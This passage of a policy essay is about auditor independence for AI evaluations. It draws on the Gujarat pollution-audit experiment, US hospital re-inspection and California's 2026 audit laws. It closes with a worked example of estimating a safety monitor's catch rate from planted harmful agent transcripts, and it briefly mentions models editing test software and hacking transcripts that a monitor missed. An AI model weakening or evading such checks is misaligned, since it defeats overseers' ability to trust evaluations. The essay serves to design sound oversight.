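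How a regulator renews an assessor's certificate matters more than the renewal date. If the regulator renews it because none of the assessor's clients has complained, the renewal relies on evidence shaped by the conduct it was supposed to check, since clients who received lenient assessments had no reason to complain. A sound renewal needs new evidence, such as the assessor's results on test cases with known answers.

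An expiry date alone isn't enough for AI certificates, because a developer may replace or retrain a model within weeks. A certificate could lapse after six months or when the developer makes a major change, whichever comes first. Assessors would then have to repeat work that will often give the same result. Expiry can also cause deadlock, for instance if an assessor needs a certified model to mark answers and that model's certificate lapses before the assessor can renew it. Staggered expiry dates or a second method of marking would help.

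The remaining procedural design is a record of what each finding relies on. The record doesn't remove any dependence itself, but without it nobody knows which dependences to remove. It would have shown which evaluations Opus 4.6 had worked on. For the test software T, a useful entry would list the version, every person or model that had edited it since the last human check, the evidence that it works, and the decisions that use it. If the company later discovers that a model edited the software badly, it can find every affected decision in minutes.

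Keeping such records takes time, and engineers may leave out dependencies they haven't noticed. A reviewer should therefore pick some entries at random and trace them back to the original files.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

The procedures above help little if the person who applies them has a reason to ignore problems. The best evidence on how to change that comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some industrial plants there had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid.

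Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. At those plants:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
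- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

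The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment made auditors less dependent on the plants' approval. The repeated measurements gave the regulator evidence about the auditors that came from neither the auditors nor the plants.

Applying the package to AI would be harder. A smokestack has an official limit and an agreed way to measure its emissions, whereas two competent assessors may disagree about how to measure a model's honesty. The parts that determine who chooses and pays the assessor would carry over easily, but the re-measurement would work only for narrower claims, such as how often a monitor detects a known kind of attack.

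### Re-inspecting accredited hospitals

American hospital accreditation is an example of a system in which the government re-inspects a sample of hospitals but lets each hospital choose its assessor. A hospital must meet federal conditions to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It can ask for a government inspection by state surveyors, or choose and pay a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission. If the government has approved the accreditor, its accreditation counts as compliance with the federal conditions.

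State surveyors then re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, calculates a "disparity rate", the share of re-inspected hospitals in which the state surveyors found a serious deficiency that the accreditor should have found but didn't. In the mid-2010s it was about 40%.

That figure doesn't mean that 40% of accredited hospitals were dangerous, since conditions can change between two visits and surveyors can disagree about how serious a problem is. A 2018 study in the *BMJ* compared death rates within 30 days of admission for common medical conditions. The rates were 10.2% at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at those that state surveyors had inspected, a difference that wasn't statistically significant by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after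 six types of surgery were almost identical. Accreditors may therefore miss many deficiencies without their hospitals' patients faring noticeably worse than patients at hospitals the government inspects.

The re-inspections still solved the problem of missing records described earlier for screening assessments, because they could reveal what the first inspectors had missed. But measuring the accreditors' error rate didn't by itself make them more thorough, and hospitals continued to choose and pay them.

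In February 2024 CMS proposed stricter rules that would limit the paid advice accreditors can give to hospitals they inspect, bring accreditors' standards closer to the federal ones, and require accreditors that perform poorly to submit an improvement plan. CMS also wanted government staff to observe some of the accreditors' inspections. Observers can notice when an inspector skips a step, but inspectors who know they are being watched will probably be more careful than usual. Observation should therefore supplement surprise second inspections, not replace them.

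### California's verification laws

In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Senate Bill 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate for their skill in assessing AI risks. The enacted text gives the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

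An executive order brought both projects forward. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

The registry law's most relevant rule to circular dependence bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system or assessment they materially designed, developed or operated for the company (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A firm that built a developer's test software therefore couldn't audit that software later. Auditors also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

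Auditors must describe in their reports any gaps in the evidence or access available to them, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. This would make it easier to trace what a finding relies on. However, the law requires auditors to give the report to the company, not to the public. It also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from using the developer's model to grade answers, so shared errors could still weaken an audit that meets every rule on independence.

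Both laws leave a larger gap in how auditors are paid. Both let auditors charge reasonable fees to the companies they assess, although SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result. Gujarat's auditors could have met that condition and still worried about losing the next contract. Neither law requires the state to repeat any of an auditor's measurements.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves earlier drafts of the bill. One would have made certification a defence to liability, and a later one would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The legislature was right to drop both provisions, because an injured person would have had to overcome a certificate from an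 organisation the developer had chosen. The drafts also limited verification organisations' designations to renewable three-year terms. The final law sets no term, though the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

The agency must try to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits that meet the law's requirements. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, this should save organisations considerable money. But accepting an earlier audit could also repeat its mistakes in a new finding, so the agency should ask what that audit relied on.

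OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom also asked four outside experts to advise on stronger rules. The resulting 85-page report, published in November, was meant partly to keep audits from becoming what Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) calls "regulatory theater". It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings,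 as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains.

The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a reason from Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report's suggestions are not binding, but legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December 2026.

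### Assurance levels and pooled funding

A law that requires an audit also has to specify how thorough the audit must be. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. Brundage and more than 30 other specialists proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 roughly matches present practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between states, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

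A published audit level would let readers distinguish SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model from a year of continuous access, which the words "independently tested" don't do. The levels mainly describe how deeply an auditor looked and how confident others can be in the result. Someone still has to confirm that an audit reached its stated level, and if only the auditor does so, the label has no outside support.

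Several proposals would stop companies from choosing and paying their assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. By its 2025 figures, each large company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big corporations pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors, pay them and rotate them among companies.

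The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign the audits. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Check on the assessor |
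|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | Central fund | Repeated measurements at a sample of plants |
| US hospital accreditation | The hospital | The hospital | State re-inspection of a sample |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | State criteria and possible loss of designation |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Possibly the state | AI companies | Revocable licences |
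| Federation of American Scientists | Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Accreditation and government oversight |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Independent fund | Leading developers | Eligibility rules and rotation |

Pooled funding removes the direct financial tie between a developer and its assessor, but the industry would still supply most of the money. If contributions are voluntary, a few large developers could threaten to leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would prevent that. The fund could also become a single point of failure, because one poor choice of method would affect every assessment it pays for. It should therefore pay for different methods as well as different organisations.

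### Does a market of auditors reward leniency?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl objects to any market in verification, arguing that auditors who compete for clients will do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one rating agency's assessment of its mortgage securities could take its business to another. Government recognition didn't stop the agencies from being lenient, because any penalty was likely to come years later and cost less than the lost business.

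The proposal's supporters include Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who set out a similar plan in 2023. They say the government would define the safety outcomes and license the auditors, and auditors who failed to secure those outcomes would lose their licences. Auditors could then compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the required outcomes, but not by accepting worse outcomes. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised California, and their report proposes letting the state revoke licences.

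This answer works only if the government can spot a lenient auditor before an accident happens. Serious AI accidents may be rare, so an auditor could be careless for years and have the same record as a good one. Revocation is a credible threat only if the government tests auditors directly, for example by repeating some of their evaluations or giving them systems with planted flaws.

Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. If auditors get the same amount of work however good they are, they have little reason to invent better tests. But Gujarat combined random assignment with pay for accuracy. An AI fund could similarly pay more, or assign more work, to auditors that find more planted flaws without raising more false alarms. Auditors would then still compete, but to satisfy a fund that wants accurate results.

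Legal requirements can also encourage superficial assessments. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry law, thinks strong requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A law that requires only a report encourages superficial work, but auditors have a reason to be thorough if they expect someone to repeat their work.

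### Who checks the checker

Having the state check the auditors may raise the question of who checks the state, which seems to lead back to Agrippa's trilemma. Accreditation bodies answer this question partly by evaluating one another. Measurement offers a better answer because each check can limit the possible error in the check below it.

Suppose a model marks transcripts from a safety test as harmful or harmless, and specialists then mark a random sample of 2,000 without seeing the model's marks. The specialists find 95 harmful transcripts, and the model had caught 76 of them, so its catch rate appears to be 80%. But the specialists may have missed some harmful transcripts too, so the company also has to check the specialists' work.

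Colleagues therefore add 200 transcripts that they know are harmful because they wrote them that way, for instance by having an agent copy a password file. The specialists catch 190 of these, or 95%. If they do equally well on real transcripts, the sample of 2,000 contained about 100 harmful ones, of which the specialists missed about 5. The model could have caught none, some or all of those 5, so its catch rate in this sample was between 76% and 81%.

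A third group of checkers could therefore change the estimate by only a few points. Sampling error is larger, at about eight points either way with 95 known cases. The company would learn more by having the specialists read more transcripts than by hiring people to check the specialists.

The checking can stop at the 200 planted transcripts because nobody has to judge whether they are harmful. A government can test its own inspectors the same way and publish the results, along with the planted cases once it has finished using them.

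The weak point is the assumption that planted transcripts are as hard to recognise as real ones. If the specialists would catch only 80% of real harmful transcripts, the sample contained about 119 real harmful transcripts, and the model's catch rate could be as low as 64%. Real incidents found in other ways are a valuable supplement, because they can include kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. For example, Anthropic found hacking transcripts that its first search had missed, and it can use them to test the next checker.
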